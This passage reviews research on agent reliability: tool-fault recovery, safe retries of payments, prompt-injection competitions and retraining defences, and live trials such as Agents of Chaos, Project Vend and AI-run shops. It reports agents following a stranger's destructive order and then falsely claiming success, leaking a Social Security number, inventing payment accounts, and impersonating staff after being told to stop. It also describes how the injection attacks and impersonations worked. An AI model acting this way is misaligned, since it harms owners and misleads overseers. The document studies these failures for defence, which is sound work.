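Zhu and colleagues found that agents' ability to recover from tool faults improved less with model size than their ability to succeed when tools worked. Across six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with an 18-point rise in success with working tools but only a 5-point rise in the rate of recovery from faults. The trend is imprecise because it rests on only six models from several companies, and size is only one part of capability.

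Adding a warning to the prompt that tools might fail, along with ways to recover, helped more. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score across the four kinds of fault from 21.9% to 42.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score with one-off silent faults from 6.8% to 43.3%. Unlike the hints in ToolBench-X, this warning came before the task and did not depend on anyone knowing that the agent had failed. The models could evidently catch many of these faults but did not look for them by default. Even with the warning, most scores remained well below those with working tools.

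### The refund that went through without a reply

Suppose the payment service refunds £38 to the customer's card, but its reply gets lost. The harness reports a timeout, and if the agent tries again, the customer gets a second £38 refund.

In *Bench2Robust*, a call that times out never runs. *When Tools Fail* also replaces the call with an error message. In both tests, an agent can safely repeat any call that returned an error, so a good score doesn't show that it would correctly handle a real payment that may have gone through despite the error.

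The table shows how much the customer ends up with under four responses to the timeout.

| Response to the timeout | If the first payment went through | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Send the request again | £76 | £38 |
| Do nothing | £38 | £0 |
| Check, then pay only if no refund exists | £38 | £38 |
| Send it again with the same idempotency key | £38 | £38 |

#### Checking the state first

The third response uses a tool that only reads the payment record, so it can't move money. The wrapper built by Mansoor and colleagues makes this check automatically. After an unclear result, it waits briefly and then reads the record. It reports success if the action is complete, makes the call again if the action is missing, and waits and checks again if the record is inconclusive.

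The check has to cover the whole result the shop wants, because a refund record might exist with the wrong amount, or with no card attached if the service crashed halfway through. The wrapper should look for a completed refund of £38 to the card that paid for order 4417.

Even a thorough check can fail if the record is out of date. Suppose 1,000 refunds of £38 time out, but 500 of them went through. Retrying all 1,000 would cost the shop £19,000 in double payments. If the shop checks first, but one check in ten uses a copy of the record that doesn't yet show the payment, 50 customers would still receive two refunds, at a cost of £1,900. Waiting longer before checking would reduce that number, but customers whose refunds had failed would also wait longer.

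#### Making a repeat harmless

An idempotency key is a label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. It protects the shop even when the shop's copy of the payment record is out of date, but only if the service supports such keys.

The key has to stay the same when the agent retries and change when the shop wants a second payment. Mansoor and colleagues calculate it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and a time window. The key therefore changes if the model words the request differently when it retries. It also changes if the retry falls into the next time window, which would happen about once in 120 times with one-hour windows and a retry after 30 seconds.

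The opposite mistake is also possible. If a customer returns two identical kettles from one order, the two legitimate refund requests might have the same contents, and the service would pay only one. The shop could avoid both problems by giving each returned item its own number and having the harness build the key from that number, without any text from the model.

#### What verified calls gained and cost

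In the simulation, the wrapper also helped when faults were less common. When 5% of calls timed out and other faults were rare, it cut the share of runs with duplicate actions from 20% to zero on the customer-account task and from 32% to zero on the invoice task. When 20% of calls timed out, the share fell from 44% to 16% on the account task and from 52% to 16% on the invoice task.

Only four of the six reductions in duplicates across three fault levels were statistically significant, because each setting had few runs. The paper's summary claims that all six were. Some duplicates remained at the higher fault rates even though the wrapper attached keys to its calls. Keys that always worked should have prevented these duplicates, so the experiment is better evidence for checking than for keys.

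The main drawback is the engineering work of defining what a completed action looks like for each task. A vague definition can lead to a missed or duplicate payment. The wrapper also adds a wait and at least one more query after an unclear result. Mansoor and colleagues did not report how much time or computing this took. For refunds, the wrapper is probably worthwhile because the shop needs to write the completion check only once and each duplicate refund costs it money.

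### Training agents with unreliable tools

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small models in simulated environments that sometimes included noise, meaning tool faults or unclear requests from users. Each model attempted each training task 64 times, with noise in at most half of the attempts. Training began without noise, and the researchers added more noise, and made it harder, once the model's success rate with noise came within five points of its rate without it.

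They compared the result with the same kind of training without noise. The next table gives success rates on τ²-bench's retail tasks and on their *AgentNoiseBench* version.

| Model and training | Normal version | Noisy version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no extra training | 35.3% | 24.1% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 46.5% | 31.8% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-8B, training with noise | 47.6% | 36.4% | 0.76 |
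| Qwen3-32B, no extra training | 49.1% | 31.1% | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary training | 58.6% | 37.7% | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-32B, training with noise | 60.3% | 43.2% | 0.72 |

Ordinary training made both models better at the tasks, but they still lost almost the same share of their success to noise. Training with noise reduced that share. These results support the argument for working on robustness directly, which the Princeton study could not test.

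The gains were still modest. Compared with ordinary training, training with noise raised scores on the noisy tests by about 4 points for the smaller model and 5 for the larger one, averaged over six sets of tasks. Scores on the normal tests rose by 1 to 2 points. The training used much the same categories of noise as the test, and some of the same researchers built both, so the results don't show how well the models would handle an unfamiliar fault.

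The amount of noise during training matters. On food-delivery tasks with noise, Qwen3-8B scored 21.5% after the gradual training and 16.0% after training without noise. When every training attempt contained noise, it scored 13.3%, and its score on the normal version of the tasks also fell.

Training with noise also made the smaller model write more. On the noisy retail tasks, its visible output roughly doubled, from about 2,200 tokens to 4,200, but its private reasoning stayed near 11,000, so the total rose by about 15%. It made fewer tool calls, 11.4 per task instead of 13.7, which could partly make up for the extra output where calls are slow or expensive.

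#### Giving the model recovery instructions

*Bench2Robust* tested adding a guide to the prompt while leaving the model unchanged. The guide listed how often runs had recovered from each error, which tools could replace one another, and rules for when to retry or ask for help. The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B on tasks with faults, using the guide during training. These are the results on the 402 retail tasks, with a 40% chance of a fault on each call.

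| Version of Qwen3-4B | Tasks completed with faults |
|---|---|
| Original model | 20.1% |
| Original model with the guide | 36.9% |
| Trained model without the guide | 26.4% |
| Trained model with the guide | 40.8% |

The guide helped more than the training, and neither noticeably changed performance with working tools. The researchers updated this version of the guide after each task, based on whether the benchmark marked the task as a success. A shop might not get such reliable feedback. But a fixed guide also helped on a larger set of tasks that included the training tasks. It raised the score from 23.2% to 37.8%, while the updated guide raised it to 41.6%.

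The guide worked best for visible faults. When a tool returned a false value, the original model did slightly worse with the guide than without it (29.2% against 33.8%), while the trained model with the guide reached 39.8%. The training helped little with other kinds of work, adding 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a separate function-calling benchmark.

When faults were present, the trained model with the guide used about two thirds more tokens than the original but completed roughly twice as many tasks, so it used about 18% fewer tokens per completed task. When the tools worked, it used about a fifth more tokens for no gain, which matters if faults are rare.

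One of the guide's rules is to retry a failed tool at least once before trying anything else. This is safe in *Bench2Robust* but not for payments whose replies can get lost. Before using this rule, the shop would need a payment tool that checks for an earlier refund or recognises a repeated request.

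## Whether more capable models are harder to hijack

Unlike a broken tool, an attacker can adapt to the agent, rewriting a planted instruction until one version works. Some of the newest models are much harder to hijack than their predecessors, but a model's training seems to matter more than its general ability.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Much of the evidence comes from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded.

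The agent called ordinary tools in 18 scenarios, for example in online shopping or healthcare. It worked on code in 15 and controlled a computer through the screen in eight. Participants controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as a product review. They saw the whole conversation up to that point, which tools the agent had used, and the exact action they had to make the agent take, but not the full tool descriptions or the model's name. They could read the agent's response to each attempt and revise the text before submitting it for judging.

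In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's reply to the user concealed that action. The organisers included the second check because users tend to read only an agent's final reply. Seven scenarios used only the first check and two used only the second.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants hijacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results and Opus in 13 of them. Across all models, attacks succeeded in 4.82% of attempts with ordinary tools, 3.13% with computer use and 2.51% with coding. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios may have looked more like the models' safety training because they drew on records of real coding sessions.

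These rates understate how often agents took the harmful action, because many attacks passed the first check but failed the second. A £500 refund costs the shop the same whether or not the agent mentions it. The last column of the next table gives an estimated rate of harmful actions, which is the success rate divided by the share of attacks passing the first check that also passed the second.

| Model | Success rate | Harmful actions that passed the second check | Estimated rate of harmful actions |
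|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 24% | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37% | 2.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 42% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | 16% |

Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition and advised on its design. The models appeared under random names, which makes it less likely that participants favoured or avoided any company's models.

### Whether capability explains the differences

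Dziemian and colleagues compared the success rate of attacks against each model with the model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly harder to hijack, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and not statistically significant (p = 0.3).

Capability may still matter, since the result comes from only 13 models. With a sample that small, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 to be significant by the usual standard, and the data are consistent with anything from a strong protective effect (a correlation of −0.74) to a weak harmful one (0.29). The data do show that capability is a poor guide to choosing a secure model. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

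The three Claude models better fit the view that more capable models are harder to hijack. Opus, the largest, resisted better than Sonnet, which resisted better than Haiku, the smallest. Since one company trained all three, differences in training are less likely to explain the order. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and harder to hijack than the older Nova 1 Premier.

But three models are a small sample, and Haiku reasoned before acting while the other two did not. Attacks succeeded 2.6 times as often against Haiku as against Opus, but Haiku's estimated rate of harmful actions was only about 1.5 times as high. Much of the gap therefore comes from the second check, because Opus's replies less often hid what it had done.

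OpenAI's models don't follow the same order. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of planted instructions, reports that attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against GPT-5-Nano, a small version of GPT-5.

A weak model may resist some attacks because it can't carry out the attacker's task. *Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2026) tested four small open models. Qwen3-8B was the best at calling tools, with 92% of its calls correct when not under attack. It was also the easiest to hijack, with success rates of 74% to 95% for three kinds of attack. The highest rate among the other models was 58%. These attacks changed the user's request or the tools rather than the results the tools returned, so they only partly resemble the attacks in the arena.

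Greater ability could make a model better at both recognising a planted instruction and carrying it out. Training could determine which effect matters more.

### Changing the training but not the model

Comparisons between finished models can't separate the effect of capability from that of training. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated them by retraining the same models to resist attacks. The researchers, from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, tested the models on 40 pairs from AgentDojo, each made up of a user task and an attack. Two automated attackers each had about 250 tries per pair and revised their text after every failure. The next table shows the results for the stronger attacker and the share of 97 ordinary tasks each model completed without an attack.

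| Model | Hijacked before | Hijacked after | Ordinary tasks before | Ordinary tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% | 93.8% | 92.8% |

Before the retraining, the least capable model was the hardest to hijack. Afterwards, all three models were much harder to hijack and about as capable as before, which is strong evidence that training can improve resistance without improving general ability.

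The training teaches a model to make two checks before it acts: whether the latest tool result contains instructions, and whether each planned call serves the user's request. It also gives the model feedback on each token it writes. The researchers calculate how likely the model would be to write that token if a note told it to ignore the planted text, and how likely if a note told it to obey. The feedback is

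$$r = \log\frac{P(\text{token}\mid\text{told to ignore})}{P(\text{token}\mid\text{told to obey})}.$$

Training gives tokens positive values to encourage them and negative values to discourage them, which helps the model learn which part of a response went wrong. If training scores only the whole attempt, an agent that stops work gets the same zero as one that obeys the attacker. Simpler training made agents less useful. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B went from completing 40% of ordinary tasks to 15%.

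#### When more training attacks gave weaker protection

He and colleagues also tested whether training on more attacks protects a model better. They used two existing programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to collect successful attacks on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found more attacks than RL-Hammer, but models trained on them were easier to hijack in three of four comparisons. The researchers' own program, PIPETTE, collected the most attacks, and training on those gave the best protection.

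The next table shows how many of the 40 test tasks attackers hijacked with the most successful of three new attacks on each model. "Rewards" means reinforcement learning, and "examples" means training the model to copy correct responses.

| Model and source of attacks | Attacks collected | Hijacked after training with rewards | Hijacked after training with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 | 6 |
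| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 7,132 | 19 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 8,299 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 10 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 1,783 | 11 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 2,112 | 4 | 2 |

There is little evidence that PISmith's larger collection gave weaker protection. Only one of the three gaps is larger than two tasks (19 versus 11 out of 40), and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in ten if the two sets of results were independent. For Llama, PISmith's collection was only 7% larger than RL-Hammer's, so those comparisons reveal little about the effect of size. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* reports that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the results cover only known weak spots.

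PIPETTE's results suggest that the variety of attacks in a collection matters more than their number. PISmith and RL-Hammer tended to reuse a few approaches in different words, while PIPETTE gives its attacking model an extra reward for finding a new approach. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the collections differed in size as well as variety, and the researchers haven't checked their automated measure of variety against human judgement. Readers can still learn little from a developer's claim to have trained on thousands of successful attacks unless the developer also says how different the attacks were.

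The low rates after retraining also depend on the attacker, which ran on a model with only 4 billion parameters. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) notes that adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences, including twelve in a single study.

### What happens when attacks move between models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 of its models and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, the most vulnerable model, and 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5. These rates are higher than those in the competition because every attack had already worked at least once.

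Attacks that had beaten strong models often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 tested attacks that had beaten Opus succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts against each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, and only 1% worked on Sonnet. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

This suggests that models from different companies share some weaknesses, so using a second model as a backup may add less protection than a shop would expect. Suppose 0.5% of attacks fool the first model and 5% fool the second. If the two fail independently, 0.025% of attacks fool both. But if 60% of the attacks that fool the first also fool the second, 0.3% fool both, which is twelve times as many.

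A fixed set of old attacks can also make a strong model look safer than it is. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, yet participants hijacked Opus in 13 scenarios. Comparisons between generations have the same problem. The old attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro, but this drop may overstate the improvement because the set included attacks that participants had developed against 2.5 Pro and none that they had developed against 3 Pro.

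Attacks don't always transfer well, even between models with the same defence. *CounterSteer* (2026) analysed a different public challenge, in which attacks that had worked on one model succeeded in 44 of 307 resubmissions (14.3%) to a second. The rate varied from 4.5% to 38.9% depending on the defence.

### Which results are comparable

An earlier competition on the same platform took place in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 60,000 times. The average success rate was 27.1% for attacks planted in outside data and 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

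The 27.1% and the arena's 3.2% have different denominators, so they don't show that agents became eight times as secure within a year. The 2025 rates divide successes by user sessions, which could include several messages, while the arena's rates divide them by attempts. Dividing the 2025 successes by attempts gives about 3.4%, almost the same as in the arena. Even these two rates are hard to compare, because most of the 2025 scenarios also allowed direct attacks, while the arena required the agent to conceal what it had done and used different models and scenarios.

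In both competitions, Claude models were the most robust, and capability was only weakly linked to resistance to attack. In 2025, for example, GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack.

Participants in 2025 made every model misbehave in every way the organisers had targeted, while Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in 24 of the arena's 37 scenarios. This is one sign of progress, but the earlier participants also made far more attempts. They averaged about 1,860 for each combination of model and scenario, compared with about 320 per scenario for Opus in the arena.

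*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the arena in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, along with a three-week bounty for attacks on agents in software that companies ship. Each round can use new scenarios and models, so a lower rate in a later round would not by itself show that models had improved.

Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for the claim that less than 1% of attacks transferred from the arena succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The closest earlier figures are the transfer rates of 2.5% for Opus 4.5 and 16% for Gemini 3 Pro. The 0.5% figure for Opus is less comparable because it covers new attempts. Even the comparison with transfer rates is uncertain, because the arena's organisers share attack data with developers, who can train on it.

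In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi calls the model's resistance to planted instructions "world class" but criticises Google's report for choosing comparisons that favour the model in some areas.

OpenAI's claim for GPT-5.6 is harder to compare. *PISmith* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model against an automated attacker that improved alongside it. On its hardest test, OpenAI reported several times fewer failures than with the previous model, with no measurable loss of general ability. But that test used direct attacks, and the relative figure doesn't show how often either model fails.

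#### New attacks on the newest models

Kurakin and colleagues tested newer models with an automated attacker that could adapt to each one. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make an agent take a specific action unrelated to the user's request. The action didn't have to be harmful, so a model could not pass just by recognising danger. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model resisted every attempt by the strongest attacker.

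| Model | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted up to 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Each newer Gemini model resisted attacks better than the one before, which supports the view that later generations are harder to hijack. But the last three models in the table, all strong on general benchmarks, resisted almost no attacks, which is more evidence that capability alone is not enough. The researchers tested Gemini without the extra defences Google normally adds, so Google's products may resist attacks better than the tested models did.

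More capable models are also better attackers. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 queries in every scenario when any of the three Flash models was the attacker, but in only 87% of scenarios when Argon itself was the attacker. A model that seems secure at release may therefore become easier to hijack as attackers get access to better models.

These percentages can't be compared directly with the arena's, because the tests count different things.

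| Test | What the percentage counts | Range or average |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 competition, planted attacks | User sessions with a success | 27.1% on average |
| 2026 arena | Attempts that succeeded | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| 2026 arena, transferred attacks | Earlier successes that worked again | 2.5% to 53% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Scenarios in which the model gave way within 320 queries | 34% to 99% |

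### What 0.5% per attempt adds up to

Even at the lowest success rate in the arena, 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. At 8.5%, eight attempts give a better-than-even chance.

The 63% assumes that every scenario is equally vulnerable, which was not true of Opus 4.5. Suppose participants spread their attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios, and Opus could not be hijacked in the 24 where it held out. In the other 13, each attempt would have about a 1.4% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be 94%. For a scenario chosen at random, that chance would be about 33%. The shop can't tell from the average whether its refund agent is like the 13 vulnerable scenarios or the other 24, so it has to test its own agent.

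Attackers learn from earlier attempts, so attempts are not independent. Against Gemini 4 Argon, the automated attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios within the first 150 queries and in another 21 within the next 170. In the arena, successes against each model also kept rising roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

### Why competition rates are not real-world frequencies

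The 0.5% success rate covers only attempts by people who were trying to hijack the agent in the competition. Most customers are not trying to do this, so the rate does not measure how often attackers hijack an agent's tasks in real use. That frequency also depends on how many of the texts an agent reads contain an attack.

Suppose the shop handles 10,000 refund requests a month and 0.5% of attacks succeed. If one request in 1,000 contains an attack, the shop can expect a successful attack about every 20 months. If an organised group puts attacks in one request in ten, the shop can expect five successful attacks a month against the same agent.

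The arena's conditions made attacks easier. Attackers could see the user's conversation and knew the exact call they needed the agent to make, information that real attackers rarely have. The organisers also asked companies to turn off separate filters that normally screen for attacks, and most of the models did not reason before acting.

Other conditions made attacks harder. Participants controlled only one piece of text and had one turn to influence the agent, and in most scenarios they also had to keep the user from noticing. A criminal who only wants £500 may not care whether the user notices. The prizes totaled $40,000, and a hijacked agent with access to a company's accounts could be worth much more.

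Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. That seems too strong, since a more skilled attacker could do better under the same conditions, and the concealment check excluded some attacks that caused the harmful action. The rates are more useful for comparing models that faced the same participants and scenarios. Estimating how often agents are hijacked in practice also requires evidence about how often people attack them.

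## What agents have done in live deployments

In a live deployment, people make requests nobody planned for, some tools turn out to be missing, and mistakes cost money, whereas benchmarks and competitions fix the agent's task in advance. The evidence comes from a laboratory trial in which researchers tried to cause failures, shops that agents ran for real customers, and agents that businesses use every day. The closer a deployment is to ordinary use, the fewer details anyone publishes about it.

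### Two weeks of trying to break six agents

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes six agents that ran for two weeks on OpenClaw, the open-source agent software. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an email account, access to the chat service Discord, and its own virtual machine with files and a command line. The agents could also rewrite their own instructions. Each was supposed to serve the interests of its owner, who had set it up. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and were encouraged to break them.

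#### The email that stayed in the mailbox

A researcher who was not the owner of an agent called Ash asked it to keep a made-up password secret. After Ash revealed that the secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it suggested other solutions. She kept insisting, and Ash eventually proposed wiping its local email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved this twice, and Ash wiped the setup and reported that the reset was complete.

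Ash had removed only its own access to email. The message was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, where the owner found it. He then had to reinstall the email software by hand.

The problem began because Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but that alone would only have left a request unfulfilled. Ash also followed a destructive order from someone who had no right to give it, then claimed a result it had not achieved. A deletion tool would have prevented the false claim but made obeying the order more harmful, because any stranger could then have had the owner's emails deleted. Checking the mailbox would have shown that the claim was false.

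#### Private data sent to a stranger

Another agent, Jarvis, managed the inbox of a fictional owner. The researchers had placed a Social Security number and bank details in an email about a shoe refund. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number. But when a researcher posed as someone working with the owner and mentioned a deadline, Jarvis listed recent emails and then sent him their contents, including the number.

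Jarvis at first listed only six emails, but when the researcher asked it to check its work, it listed all 18. Asking an agent to double-check normally makes it more reliable, but here it helped the attacker get the full list.

#### A change of name

One researcher changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID didn't match and refused his requests. He then opened a private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted him as the owner. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings and gave him administrative access.

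Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's instructions. A stronger fix would be for the harness to check the sender's ID against the owner's before it runs any privileged command, so that the result doesn't depend on the model.

A researcher also found a lasting way to plant instructions for Ash. He persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to store a link to the document in its memory. He could still edit the document, and he later added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. Ash followed these rules and tried to talk other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

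#### Attempts that failed

The agents resisted other attacks. One refused to pass on instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, and it ignored fake system tags through more than 14 variations. A request to forge the sender's address on an email also failed. Jarvis refused to change a bank account number in stored emails, even though the researcher who asked had already got it to send him the emails' contents.

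Two agents correctly rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. However, they confirmed this by asking the owner on Discord, through one of the accounts the impostor supposedly controlled. If the warning had been true, the same check would have reassured them just as much.

#### Why the cases give no failure rate

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain vulnerabilities exist, which takes only one example. They did not document every unsuccessful attempt, so their results can't be used to calculate how often the agents fail. For example, several people tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, which could mean one success in five attempts or one in fifty.

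The number of cases doesn't show how often agents fail. The paper has eleven main cases, but one mostly describes two agents helping each other download research papers. Ash, which runs on Kimi K2.5, appears in seven of the eleven. That might mean Kimi K2.5 is easier to mislead than Claude Opus 4.6, or only that more people spent time on Ash. The software was also unfinished, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. The study does establish that agents with these permissions can fail in these ways when they receive ordinary-looking messages.

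### A shop in an office

Anthropic's Project Vend had real customers, most of whom worked for the company. In the first phase, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents in real businesses, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisting of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, called Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on the messaging service Slack. It could also email Andon Labs, which restocked the shelves and secretly acted as the wholesaler.

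Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests and refused orders for dangerous items, but it made poor business decisions and was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. Staff talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When an employee pointed out that almost all its customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

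The largest loss came from metal cubes, which had become a craze in the office. Claudius had a working search tool but quoted prices for the cubes without any research, and it sold them for less than it had paid.

#### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the shop expanded to New York and London and mostly stopped having loss-making weeks.

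| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 |
| Research | Web search | Better search and a web browser |
| Records | The agent's own notes | Customer database, and an inventory that shows what each item cost |
| Payment | Often after the agent had ordered the goods | Links that let the agent collect money before ordering |
| Other agents | None | A "chief executive" and a maker of branded goods |

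According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting on a new product. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic. Claudius could already search the web in the first phase, but it also needed a rule that made it do so at the right moment.

The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because Anthropic replaced the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, and the staff were also getting tired of repeatedly asking Claudius for discounts.

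The chief executive, a second agent called Seymour Cash, was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots, which limits how well one can supervise the other.

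One of Seymour's messages to Claudius gives a rare look at the takings: $408.75 for one day, and $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000. It puts the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. The error is harmless, but an agent's summary of its finances can't replace the financial records.

#### Manipulation and bad judgement

Staff could still mislead Claudius in the second phase. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". Claudius accepted the claim. It later announced that a colleague called Mihir had become the real chief executive, and the organisers had to step in.

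Other mistakes involved no deception. An engineer asked whether the shop would fix a price now for onions to be bought in January. Both agents supported the idea until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a guard for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

Anthropic then lent the system to the Wall Street Journal, whose reporters tried the setups from both phases. They manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Better tools and procedures had improved the agent's trade with honest customers much more than its resistance to dishonest ones.

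### A store and a café open to the public

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco managed by an AI agent called Luna. The store had $100,000, a company credit card and a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made nearly all the decisions about stock, design and hiring, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). People helped with the lease and permits. Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day but found an employee who could come in at the last minute.

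After four months, the store was down $62,000. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays reporting by the New York Times, says that Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left nobody to open the store, and had excused all 27 late arrivals. It posted one employee's salary in a public channel and offered another an advance through the payment service Venmo, where it had no account. Claudius had invented a payment account a year earlier while running on a much older model, so this kind of mistake has persisted across several model generations.

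The $62,000 loss is weaker evidence about Luna's performance than it seems. Four months' rent was $30,000, nearly half the loss if it came out of the same money, and SFist reports that the founders never expected the store to be lucrative. Nobody ran a similar store under a human manager for comparison.

#### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm opened in the same month with a budget of about $21,000 and an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered the bread too late and the staff had to take sandwiches off the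 menu.

Andon Labs suspects that Mona lost track of its earlier orders once they no longer fitted in its context. This would explain repeat orders, and including a list of past purchases in every context might prevent them. It explains less well why Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes this incident from the company's own account. When the staff objected, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded.

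A Stockholm café run by Mona, an AI agent, spent $15,000 with suppliers and took in $9,000 in about two months, according to a summary of an Andon Labs talk published by AI Engineer (2026). Andon Labs described the agent as easy to fool. It replaced Gemini with a GPT model, and results then improved modestly. Some improvement was likely anyway, because a new café buys its initial stock only once. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the cost of running the model matched or exceeded the takings.

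Mona's most worrying behaviour was impersonating Andon Labs employees. It wrote to the alcohol licensing office under one employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. After being told to stop, it did it again under another employee's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

#### How much people were doing

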